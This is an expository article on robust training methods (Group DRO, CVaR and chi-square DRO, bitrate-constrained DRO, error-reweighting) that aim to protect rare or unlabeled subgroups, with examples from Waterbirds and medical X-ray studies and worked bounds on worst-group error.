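# Robust training for rare cases that overseers cannot list in advance

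## Why does ordinary training neglect rare cases, and what does it mean that nobody listed them?

Robust training is a family of machine-learning methods for keeping a model's errors low on unusual kinds of input as well as on average. A model is a function with adjustable numerical parameters, such as a neural network that takes in an X-ray image and returns a diagnosis. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs match the known right answers for a set of examples. Most training procedures measure this match by averaging over all the examples, so a model can have an excellent average while failing nearly every time on some small part of the cases. The overseer, meaning whoever specifies, trains, tests or approves the model, is responsible for those failures too.

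Overseers who know which cases are at risk can mark them in the data and train for them directly. Because overseers often do not know, researchers have developed group-agnostic methods, which train without these marks. Researchers disagree about how far overseers can rely on these methods, which might guarantee something about cases that nobody named or might only raise scores on the cases that researchers happened to test.

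### The arithmetic of an average

A loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on one example. In the simplest version it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, though training usually works with a smoother quantity that keeps falling as the model puts more probability on the right answer. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way to train, takes n examples with inputs x and labels y and looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over them:

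(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Every example counts equally, and nothing else counts.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds, an image dataset that has become the standard illustration of this problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so the background predicts the label very well. A link like this, which holds in the training data but not in general, is called a spurious correlation. The kind of bird and the kind of background together define four groups, which are sets of cases on which someone judges performance separately. *ExMap* (2024), which uses the same dataset, gives the size of each group.

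| Group | Training images | Share of the data | Accuracy of a classifier that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |

A classifier that ignored the bird would get 4,555 of the 4,795 images right, for an average accuracy of 95.0%. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group it handles worst, would be zero.

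The average loss L is a weighted sum of the groups' losses, L = α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + α₃L₃ + α₄L₄, where a group's prevalence α is its share of the data. For the 56 waterbirds on land, α is about 0.012, so if the loss on them rises by a full unit, the average rises by 0.012. A change that lowers the loss on landbirds over land by 0.02 lowers the average by 0.015, so under ERM the two changes together count as an improvement.

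By the same sum, a low average loss is compatible with a high loss on a rare group. Losses are never negative, so α times the group's loss cannot exceed L, and the group's loss can be as high as L/α. With an average error of 1%, the error can be 86% on a group as rare as waterbirds on land, and 100% on any group that makes up less than 1% of cases.

This explanation is incomplete, because a large neural network can fit every training image without trading one group against another. The ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues reached 100% training accuracy on all four groups, but on new images it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. So how a network comes to fit its data must matter as well.

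*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) works this out for a small artificial case. The inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries agree, a rule that a network can only learn by combining them. The third entry is a shortcut: it equals the label except in a minority of cases, which make up a fraction λ of the total. A two-layer network is trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of making repeated small corrections on batches of examples. At the start, the network's weight on the third entry grows exponentially fast. Once the network classifies the majority by a wide margin, those examples produce hardly any further correction, and learning of the true rule stalls. As the strings get longer, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority, even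 with enough data to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut. The theorem needs an extreme correlation, with λ shrinking towards zero as the strings grow. For a constant λ, the paper offers only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network does eventually learn the true rule while keeping the shortcut.

### Hidden subtypes in medical images

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, and its makers chose the imbalance. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found much the same pattern in hospital data, which they call hidden stratification. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually and clinically different subsets that the dataset does not mark, and the overall result hides a poor result on one of them.

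Their most worrying case concerns pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. A network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.87 for this condition, close to the published figure. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert as treatment. Labeling the test set for drains showed that the AUC was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, the easier cases dominated the overall score. Patients without a drain have not yet been treated, and an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

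A second network, which detected hip fractures, had a near-perfect AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of the 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones (through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. These figures imply that cervical fractures made up about seven of the roughly twelve missed fractures, but only 13% of all fractures.

Rarity is only one reason a model does poorly on a group of cases. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that images with metal hardware, 11% of the abnormal cases, scored 0.98, compared with 0.91 for the abnormal class as a whole, presumably because metal is easy to see. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases but scored only 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and only 60% of such cases had originally been labeled abnormal. A group's prevalence determines how much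 it counts in the average, but does not by itself predict whether the model will fail on it.

### Three ways for a group to be off the list

The X-rays without drains were already in the data before the radiologist's audit, which changed only what people knew about them. A method that works for one state of knowledge can be useless for another, so three situations need separate names.

- An unlabeled group is present in the data and people know that it matters, but nothing marks its members. A hospital that knows about the chest drains and has never recorded them is in this position. It can pay a radiologist to label a sample.
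- An unrecognized group is also present in the data, but nobody yet knows that it matters. The X-rays without drains were such a group before the audit. No one can commission labels for a distinction that no one has drawn.
- An absent group arises in use and has no examples in the training data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues mention the visual traces of new treatments and pathologies that nobody has seen before. Extra weight cannot help here, because there is nothing to put the weight on.

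A group can change status. The audit changed the drain-free cases from unrecognized to unlabeled, and the radiologist's labels then put them on the list. The literature often doesn't distinguish unrecognized groups from unlabeled ones. For example, *Let Samples Speak* (2025) describes real-world settings in which groups have no labels and nobody knows how they formed.

Better record-keeping is only a partial remedy. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises evaluating each relevant subset separately, which requires metadata that identify the subsets. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that failures do not necessarily follow the metadata developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason, which is that performance can drop because of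 properties of the image signal that no clinical log records. More generally, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that if the person listing the subtypes leaves out an important one, complete labels for everything else do not protect against failure on it.

Experiments in this field mostly simulate unlabeled groups by taking a dataset whose groups are known, such as Waterbirds, and withholding the group labels during training. Researchers often still use the labels outside training. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) lists several well-known methods that train without group labels but use them on the validation data, the held-out examples used to choose settings. The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, because Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced it to compare methods on stable settings. They could do this only because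 they already knew about the group, and they warn that a validation set in practice would probably be as skewed as the training data.

### Four kinds of shift

What an overseer knows about a group is one matter, and why a model fails on it is another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, sorted the reasons into four. They treat every input as a set of core features, such as the shape of the bird, plus attributes that should not matter, such as the background. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of a label y, given the input, into three factors:

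P(y | input) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(attribute | y, core) / P(attribute | core)] × P(y)

The leftmost factor measures how strongly the core features indicate the label, and it is the one a model should rely on. The middle factor measures how closely the attribute is associated with the label, and P(y) is how common the label is. Differences between training and use can distort either of the last two.

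In a spurious correlation, an attribute accompanies a label in training but not in use. For example, water behind a landbird raises the model's confidence in the wrong answer. In attribute imbalance, some attribute values are much rarer than others within the same class, as when a hospital has few images from one type of scanner, and the model is less confident on those images. In class imbalance, the label is rare, and the model is biased against predicting it. The last kind, which Yang and colleagues call attribute generalization, involves attribute values with no training examples, and it produces absent groups.

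Real datasets mix these problems. Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds as having all of them except unseen attributes. Bird type is correlated with background, only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, and only 26% have water backgrounds. Across 20 algorithms and 12 datasets, they found consistent gains over ERM for spurious correlations and class imbalance, little gain for attribute imbalance, and none for unseen attributes. Success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a method will help a group that a model neglects for some other reason.

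### Group DRO, for overseers who have a list

An overseer with a list of groups can change what training minimizes. In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the overseer chooses a set of data distributions that the model might encounter in use, called an uncertainty set. Training then looks for the parameters with the lowest expected loss under the worst of these distributions, rather than under a single distribution.

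In Group DRO the uncertainty set consists of every possible mixture of the listed groups, in any proportions. The loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, and a weighted average can never exceed its largest term. The worst mixture is therefore the one that consists entirely of the worst group, and the objective becomes

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss on group g. Prevalence has dropped out. The background-only classifier has an error of 5% by the standard of ERM and of 100% by the standard of Group DRO.

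Training proportions can be an accident of how people collected the data, which is a good reason to ignore them. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) considers patients grouped by the medical tests they have had. Each group's share depends on how often doctors ordered that combination of tests, and it may change as clinical practice does.

Group DRO, the training algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, keeps a weight for each group. At each step it takes an example, raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. It then updates the model's parameters in proportion to the group's weight, so groups with high loss have more influence on training. The algorithm requires a group label on every training example, but not on the inputs the model receives in use. With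 the best settings for each method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.4% for Group DRO and 63.7% for ERM, while average accuracy was 3.5 points lower for Group DRO.

A list of groups can help even when it is imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues also trained models to recognize blond hair in a set of celebrity photographs where blond men are rare. Instead of gender, they supplied the attribute "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes, including eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups in all. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct list and 37.8% for ERM. This is encouraging, but lipstick is a close stand-in for gender in such photographs, so the experiment tests an imprecise list and gives little evidence about one that leaves something out.

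### What happens to a group left off the list

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, took up the gap. Their Proposition 3.3 assumes a population that divides into two or more non-overlapping groups, each with a positive share of the training distribution. It concerns risk, the expected loss over the whole population, so it sets aside the errors that come from a finite sample. The claim is that there is at least one group for which, if the overseer omits it from the list, one or both of the following hold:

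- The ERM model is already an optimal solution of Group DRO on the shortened list, so the robust objective need not give anything beyond ordinary training.
- Some optimal solution of Group DRO on the shortened list has a higher risk on the omitted group than the ERM model has.

Suppose there are two candidate models, and group A makes up 90% of the data and group B 10%. Model 1 has an error of 5% on A and 50% on B. Model 2 has an error of 15% on A and 20% on B. ERM selects Model 1 because its average error is lower, at 9.5% against 15.5%. Group DRO with both groups listed selects Model 2 because its worst group error is lower, at 20% against 50%. If the overseer forgets to list B, Group DRO selects Model 1, as ERM does, and the error on B is 50%. If the overseer forgets A, Group DRO selects Model 2, and the error on A is 15%, three times what it would be under ERM.

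The proof relies on the fact that a model whose group risks differ from those of the ERM model must be worse on at least one group, since otherwise its average risk would be lower and ERM would have selected it. Suppose the Group DRO solution for the full list differs from the ERM model in this way. Then it is worse than ERM on some group, and the proof omits that group from the list. The old solution may still be optimal for the remaining groups, and it is already worse than ERM on the omitted one. Or the remaining groups may allow a better optimum. Any solution that reaches it must do at least as badly on the omitted group as the old solution did, because otherwise it would have had a lower worst-group risk on the full list. If the ERM model already solves the full problem, the proof instead omits the group on which that model has its lowest risk, and a similar argument applies.

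Gourabathina and colleagues stress that this is an existence result and that not every omitted group suffers. It also does not quantify the harm. The group used in the proof is either one on which full Group DRO does worse than ERM or one on which ERM does best, so it may well be a large and easy group, like A in the toy case. The proposition refutes the idea that protecting the listed groups automatically protects the rest, but it does not show that an overlooked minority will do worse.

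Their evidence for that comes from synthetic data. They gave one to four known groups a feature that goes with the label and a second that goes against it, then reversed the features' roles in a smaller, omitted group. Group DRO on the known groups lowered accuracy on the omitted group by 6 to 40 percentage points relative to ERM. The data were designed to create conflict, and the comparison also favored ERM, which trained on the omitted group's examples while Group DRO gave them no weight. An unrecognized group often lies inside the listed ones, as the drain-free X-rays lie inside the pneumothorax class, and then it keeps some weight. Still, evidence from images points the same way. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a 2023 finding by Li and colleagues, which they called the Whac-a-Mole effect, that when a dataset contains several shortcuts, training that suppresses one can strengthen the model's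 reliance on another.

### What a guarantee would have to specify

Unlike a better score, a safety guarantee would have to state which cases it covers, how much error it rules out, what it assumes, and whether an overseer can check those assumptions. Group DRO does not fully meet this standard even with a complete list of the rare cases.

Group DRO's guarantee covers an exactly defined set of cases, namely any mixture of the listed groups. Sagawa and colleagues leave shifts beyond those groups to future work. The guarantee does not ensure a low error, because the lowest attainable worst-group loss may still be high, and a low training loss need not carry over to new inputs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also makes the second point. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' own runs, Group DRO reached 100% training accuracy on every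 Waterbirds group but 76.9% test accuracy on the worst group. The assumptions include correct group labels and future members of each group that resemble those in the training data. The proof that the algorithm converges also requires a convex loss (one with no separate valleys in which training can get stuck), which neural networks do not have.

An overseer can pay to check the error on a listed group directly. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 independent cases from the group, its error rate there is below 1% with 95% confidence. If the group is as rare as waterbirds on land, a random sample would need about 26,000 images to include 300 of them, and someone would have to pick them out. With enough money, this can be done for an unlabeled group. But nobody knows which cases to collect for an unrecognized group, and no sample from the training population contains cases from an absent group.

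Group-agnostic methods rely on assumptions instead of a list of groups. Gourabathina and colleagues, who propose one such method, say it requires the relevant failures to occur in the data used to adapt the model and to be concentrated enough for a simple correction to reach them. An overseer cannot directly verify either condition for a group that nobody has recognized.

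## What does distributionally robust optimization promise when groups are unlabeled?

An overseer without a list of groups can still set a minimum size, for example by asking for low loss on every group that makes up at least 10% of the data. DRO then trains against the worst possible group of that size, so it covers groups that nobody has labeled or recognized. The resulting guarantee has a short proof, but it is weak. For plain error rates, it adds nothing to what the average error already implies.

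### A bound that needs only a group's size

Let P be the distribution of all cases, P_g the distribution of cases in group g, and α the group's prevalence. The population is a mixture of the group and everything else:

P = αP_g + (1 − α)P_rest

The last term cannot be negative, so αP_g never exceeds P, which means the group's density is at most 1/α times the population's. For example, if a group makes up 10% of the data, no kind of case can be more than ten times as common in the group as it is overall.

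The group fares worst if it consists entirely of the cases with the highest losses. But it has to fill a share α of the population, so its expected loss can't exceed the average loss over the worst α share of cases. This average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, a measure of risk that is also common in finance. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it as

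CVaR_α(θ) = min over η of { η + (1/α) E[(ℓ − η)₊] },

where ℓ is the loss of the model with parameters θ on a random case, and (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold η, or zero if it does not. The best threshold is the one that the worst α share of cases lie above.

The proof is short in this form. Any loss is at most η + (ℓ − η)₊, so averaging over the group gives L_g ≤ η + E_g[(ℓ − η)₊], where E_g is the average within the group. By the density argument, the group average of a nonnegative quantity is at most 1/α times its average over everyone, so L_g ≤ η + (1/α) E[(ℓ − η)₊]. This holds for every η, including the one that minimizes the right-hand side, so L_g ≤ CVaR_α.

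Suppose eight of ten equally common cases have a loss of 0.1, one has 0.5 and one has 2.0. The average loss is 0.33. At α = 0.2 the CVaR is 1.25, the average loss of the two worst cases, and no group of two or more cases can have a higher average loss.

Duchi and Namkoong point out that, conversely, any distribution whose density is at most 1/α times the population's is a possible group with a share of at least α. Some conceivable group therefore always attains the CVaR, so no smaller bound can be correct if the overseer assumes only a minimum group size.

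At α = 1, CVaR is the average loss and DRO is the same as ERM. As α shrinks towards zero, only the very worst cases count. Duchi and Namkoong illustrate this with a simple problem in which a model must give one estimate for several populations with different means. ERM returns the overall mean. As α goes to zero, the CVaR solution moves to the point that minimizes the largest distance to any population's mean, even though the data don't include population labels.

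### The chi-square version

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used a different uncertainty set. They measure the distance of a distribution Q from the population P by the chi-square divergence,

D(Q‖P) = E_P[(q/p − 1)²],

where q/p is the ratio of the two densities. The uncertainty set contains every Q within some radius r. If a group's distribution is within the radius, the worst expected loss in the set is at least as high as the group's loss, so minimizing the former puts a ceiling on the latter.

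Hashimoto and colleagues give the required radius as r = (1/α − 1)². Their proof uses the same density argument. The density ratio lies between 0 and 1/α, so for a group of at most half the population it differs from 1 by at most 1/α − 1, and squaring this bound gives the radius.

A radius of (1/α − 1)² is sufficient but larger than necessary. At α = 0.1 it is 81, which would be needed only if the density ratio were 10 everywhere, and that is impossible because the ratio must average 1 over the population. If the group is a distinct tenth of the population, the ratio is 10 on that tenth and 0 on the rest, so the divergence is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9. In general, the divergence is the average squared ratio, minus 1. Because the ratio averages 1 and never exceeds 1/α, its average square is at most 1/α, so a radius of 1/α − 1 is always enough.

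As with CVaR, the worst case has a dual form, an equivalent expression that replaces the search over distributions by a search over one threshold:

R(θ; r) = min over η of { η + √(1 + r) · √(E[(ℓ − η)₊²]) }

(The constant that Hashimoto and colleagues print has 2(1/α − 1)² + 1 under the root. It matches a definition of the divergence with an extra factor of one half, and with their own definition it makes the bound looser still.)

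Cases with a loss below the threshold η contribute nothing to the expectation, so training ignores them, and their losses can rise as far as η without changing the objective. Above η, the square gives more influence to higher losses. If two cases have the same loss gradient, one that exceeds η by 0.4 contributes twice as much to the parameter update as one that exceeds it by 0.2. Under CVaR, all cases above the threshold have equal weight. In practice, Hashimoto and colleagues fix a value of η, train on the average of (ℓ − η)₊² by ordinary gradient methods, and search over η, all without group labels.

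In one example, the model has to pick a single number close to the data points of two groups, and the minority group is 10% of the data. ERM returns about −1.0, where the majority lies. DRO returns a number close to 0, halfway between the groups. DRO's worst-case distribution drops the points within a distance η of the estimate and gives extra weight to those farther away, so the minority contributes a large part of the loss.

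This example suits the method because losses are similar within each group and differ between groups. In the least favorable case, a group with a low average loss has a small tail of members with very high losses. DRO then puts its weight on that tail, even though the group as a whole is already doing well.

### When the loss counts errors

An overseer of a classifier usually cares about the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Let e be the average error. If e is less than α, the worst α share of cases contains all the mistakes and, for the rest, correct answers, so

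CVaR_α = min(1, e/α).

The same limit follows from the arithmetic of an average, without any robust training. The table shows the highest group error that each version allows when the average error, e, is 2%. For the chi-square versions, the worst distribution within radius r has an error of e + √(r·e(1 − e)), capped at 1.

| Group's share α | CVaR | Chi-square, r = 1/α − 1 | Chi-square, r = (1/α − 1)² |
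|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 16% | 16% |
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 58% |
| 10% | 20% | 44% | 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An average error of 2% would be respectable for many classifiers, but a classifier with that average could still be wrong on 20% of a group that makes up 10% of cases, or on every case in a group that makes up 1%. For the average error to guarantee an error of at most 5% on every group that makes up 0.1% of cases, it would have to be at most 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.005%, or one mistake in 20,000 cases.

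The formula also shows that the zero-one CVaR depends only on how many mistakes a model makes, regardless of which groups they fall in. In the earlier toy case, Model 1 had the lower average error but failed on half of the smaller group. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is 95% for Model 1 and 100% for Model 2, so minimizing CVaR selects Model 1, as ERM does, while Group DRO with the full list of groups selects Model 2.

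Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this problem is general for uncertainty sets based on f-divergences, a family of distance measures that includes the chi-square divergence. Under the zero-one loss, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%, one model has a lower worst-case error than another exactly when it has a lower average error. An overseer who picks training settings by worst-case error on held-out data therefore picks the same settings as one who uses average error.

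Training uses smoother losses, so this result does not settle what DRO does in practice. Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems that address this. The first assumes an unlimited class of models, access to the true training distribution, and a standard classification loss such as the logistic or cross-entropy loss. Under these conditions, DRO has a solution that predicts the most probable label for every input, as ordinary training would. The second applies to models with a single numerical output, including neural networks trained on finite data. It shows that any point where DRO training can come to rest is also one where ordinary training can come to rest with a steeper loss, one that penalizes high losses more heavily.

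These theorems are sometimes less damaging than they seem, because they assume an unlimited model. Groups compete for a model's accuracy mainly because the model is limited or the data are finite, and the assumption removes that competition. With a limited model, a steeper loss can produce a different classifier from the original loss, and it may well be better for a neglected group. But the steeper loss gives more weight to any case with a high loss, including outliers, and not to neglected groups in particular.

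Hu and colleagues tested this with linear models on four datasets in which they had merged the original classes into broader ones, much as a label like "lung cancer" merges several subtypes. They measured each model's error under the worst shift in the proportions of the original classes, up to a set limit. DRO that was not given those classes did worse than ERM on all four, by 0.6 to 8.0 percentage points. A version that allowed only the proportions of the classes to change did better than ERM on all four, by 2.7 to 11.6 points. That version requires the user to supply the grouping, so it helps an overseer who has a list of the groups.

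### Users who leave

Hashimoto and colleagues got more favorable experimental results. They studied services that retrain on data from their own users. If a service works badly for some group, members of the group leave, the next training set contains fewer of them, and the retrained model serves the remaining ones even worse.

In their simulation, two groups start out equal, and each gains 1,000 new users per round. A linear classifier can be accurate for both groups, but the best classifier for one group alone is no better than guessing on the other. Users leave in proportion to the errors they experience. Under ERM, chance differences in accuracy leave one group slightly smaller, so the next model favors the other group a little more. In most runs, the shrinking group's accuracy falls rapidly after about 300 rounds. Under DRO, it stays at about 80%.

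The experiments used a threshold set for a minimum group size of 20%. In a further test, the minority was as small as 1% of the data, and the model still classified 75% of it correctly. This result is encouraging, but the theory does not explain it, since a bound for groups of 20% guarantees little for a group of 1%.

For the second experiment, which involved real people, Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had sorted into African-American English and Standard American English. They trained five simple language models with ERM and five with DRO, varying the share of African-American English from 10% to 90%. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each retyped ten tweets from one of the two sets with the help of one system. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep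 using the system. Hashimoto and colleagues used the responses of 1,000 users to simulate how the user base would develop.

In that simulation, DRO raised median satisfaction in the minority group from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight decrease for the majority. Part of the gain may have come from a preference that the training loss did not reflect, since the workers' comments suggested that they valued having slang completed more than common words. The workers also retyped tweets from a group they did not necessarily belong to, and nobody observed whether users actually left over time.

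The paper describes the method as unsuitable for high-stakes fairness applications such as loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the high-loss minority that DRO protects may differ from the demographic groups that have suffered from bias. It also proves that the method can keep a group from shrinking below a minimum share over time. The proof requires the worst-case loss to stay under a limit that depends on how users react to errors, and the paper acknowledges that this condition is hard to verify.

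### Ruling out some of the possible groups

Because some conceivable group always attains the CVaR, a tighter bound has to exclude groups by assumption. There are two well-developed attempts.

*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) assumes that groups differ only in which inputs they contain, so a given input has the same label probabilities in every group. This rules out groups made up of cases that simply had unlucky labels. The method averages the loss over the possible labels for each input, then takes the CVaR of these averages, which can't be higher than the ordinary CVaR.

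In one example, 85% of the cases have positive inputs and noisy labels, and the other 15% have negative inputs and follow a different, noiseless trend. Empirical risk minimization fits the majority and does badly on the minority. DRO over all possible groups concentrates on majority cases whose labels happen to be far from the trend. Once the noise is averaged out, the worst group is one with a high expected loss.

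If the input fully determines the label, there is no noise to average out and the bound is the same as before. Waterbirds is close to this case, since a clear photograph is enough to identify the kind of bird. The method helps with noisy outcomes, such as human ratings or predictions of behavior.

It also needs a lot of data. If a dataset has several labels for each input, as when several people rate the same pair of words, the average loss for each input is easy to estimate. But usually each input occurs only once, so the method has to estimate that average from similar inputs, which requires the expected loss to change smoothly from one input to the next. Even then, the guaranteed estimation error shrinks only like n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)), where n is the number of examples, d the number of input features, and p a setting between 1 and 2. With ten features and p = 2, halving the guaranteed error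 takes about 2,000 times as much data. For ordinary CVaR, where the error shrinks like 1/√n, it takes four times as much.

Duchi and colleagues think this rate is pessimistic, and their simulations support them. With 50 features, their method beat both ERM and ordinary DRO once it had more than 1,000 examples. On a recidivism dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone will commit another crime, they compared errors on seven splits of the population that people would ask about, by age, race, sex and type of offense. ERM had an error of 37.5% to 44.6% on the worse-off side of each split. Ordinary CVaR training raised these errors by 1.2 to 7.4 points, even though it minimizes a valid upper bound on every group's loss. Their method, with the better of two smoothness settings, lowered six of the errors by 1.1 to 2.6 points and raised the seventh by 0.4.

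The assumption about labels can also fail. In the recidivism case, unrecorded factors such as income and location probably differ between racial groups and affect the outcome. Duchi and colleagues account for this with a limit, δ, on how far unrecorded factors can change the expected loss. An overseer has to supply δ, and as it grows, the method turns back into DRO over all possible groups.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) instead assumes that, among cases with the same label, group membership depends on something simple, such as background color or brightness. This assumption fits image classification better. "Simple" means that a function describing the group takes few bits to encode, given a prior over which functions are likely. Randomly mislabeled examples have no simple feature in common, so they do not form a group under this definition.

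In practice, a second network assigns the weights. For each example, it takes the label and the main network's internal features and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. The two networks train in turns, the second to put weight on high-loss examples and the main one to lower the weighted loss. The weighting network is kept small or heavily penalized so that it can't single out individual examples.

The guarantee on simple groups has an estimation error of roughly (M/α)·√((γ + C)/n), where γ is the number of bits allowed, M is the largest possible loss, and C grows with the complexity of the model. Allowing fewer bits reduces the data needed, but the error still scales with 1/α, so by this formula going from groups of 10% to groups of 1% takes a hundred times as many examples for the same precision. The theorem covers bounded losses that vary smoothly with the parameters, and the paper notes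 that training a neural network is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

The experiments used Waterbirds, the celebrity photographs labeled by hair color, and a set of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not. The worst-group accuracies below use the better of the paper's two variants for each dataset.

| Training method | Waterbirds | Celebrity photographs | Online comments |
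|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0% | 46.9% | 57.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.5% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO | 86.4% | 80.9% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.1% | 88.4% | 70.0% |

The restriction closes most of the gap between CVaR DRO and Group DRO. But in Waterbirds, at least, researchers built the groups around a simple feature, the background, so the data satisfy the assumption of simple groups by design. On two datasets without such groups, one of satellite images and one of tissue slides from different hospitals, *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports results about equal to ERM's. An overseer who has not recognized a group cannot know whether it is simple in the required sense.

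### What has to be true for the bound to hold

An overseer can rely on the basic CVaR bound only if they have a lower limit on the group's prevalence, the training distribution contains the group, the labels are correct, and the trained model's objective value is small on fresh data.

The minimum prevalence, α, has to be chosen without measurement, because nobody can measure the prevalence of a group that nobody has recognized. If the group is smaller than assumed, the bound weakens in proportion. With α set to 10%, the bound for a group of 1% is ten times as high as for a group of 10%. Setting α very low to be safe makes the objective depend on a handful of examples. Duchi and Namkoong regard the right choice of uncertainty set as an open question. Among other approaches, they suggest sorting the data by the value to be predicted, dividing it into five parts, and choosing the settings that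 do best on held-out examples from the worst part. They add that this does not extend the formal guarantee.

A group with no cases in the training distribution has no finite density ratio, so no value of α covers it. For groups that are present, the bound applies to the average loss within the group, so it holds even if the group becomes far more common in use. If a hospital starts to see many more patients with an untreated collapsed lung, the same bound applies to them, provided the new patients resemble the old ones.

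The accuracy of the answer labels matters because the loss measures disagreement with the recorded answer, even when that answer is wrong. At a target of 0.005%, one wrong label in 20,000 uses up the entire allowance. Some methods, such as the one in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026), discard the highest-loss cases before taking the worst case. However, *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the guarantees of an earlier method of this kind depend on assumptions about how large the losses can get.

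*Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) points out that DRO can't do better on a group than the best model of the same kind trained for that group alone. If a camera produces poor images, the loss on them may stay high however heavily DRO weights them, and DRO may sacrifice accuracy everywhere else for small gains there. The paper recommends finding the best achievable performance for each group separately before using DRO, which is possible only for groups that have been identified. Otherwise, an overseer who sees a high CVaR can't tell whether the cause is a neglected group, bad labels or cases that no model could get right.

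Finally, the CVaR has to be measured on fresh data, since a large network can bring the loss on its own training examples close to zero. Some theorems bound the true CVaR without a separate test set. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) restates one by Mhammedi and colleagues. The bound is the CVaR on the training data plus terms that grow with the distance between the learned distribution over models and a distribution fixed in advance.

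A plain test is enough to bound error rates on groups that nobody has named or labeled. If a model makes no mistakes on about 60,000 independent new cases with correct labels, its average error is below 0.005% with 95% confidence, so its error on every group that makes up at least 0.1% of cases is below 5%. This holds whether the overseer trained the model with DRO or ERM.

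## How do methods that reweight a model's own mistakes work?

CVaR DRO puts all its weight on the examples that currently have the highest loss, so the examples it selects change as the model changes. Another family of group-agnostic methods trains a first model, then gives more weight to the examples that model gets wrong, or gets right with little confidence, when training a second model or retraining part of the first. These methods have no general guarantee like the CVaR bound. They rely on neural networks' tendency to learn easy features before hard ones.

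### Why the mistakes might fall in neglected groups

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) measured this tendency with pictures of handwritten digits, where each digit had its own color in 99% of the training images. A network trained to name the digit was right 50% of the time on test images in which color and digit were unrelated, compared with 96% for a network whose training images lacked the correlation. When the network instead had to name the color, and the digit was the misleading clue, accuracy was close to 100% with or without the correlation. The spurious correlation did harm only when the misleading feature was easier to learn than the right one.

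When the misleading feature was easier to learn, the loss on images that fit the correlation quickly fell to nearly zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and started to fall only later. Early in training, a network therefore makes most of its mistakes on the exceptions.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, state the assumption formally: the first model has probability 1 − ε, for some small ε, of predicting the label that usually accompanies the misleading attribute. If ε is zero, the model is right on every example that fits the correlation and wrong on every exception, so its mistakes are exactly the examples from the neglected groups. The methods below differ mainly in how they try to get such a model and how they use its mistakes.

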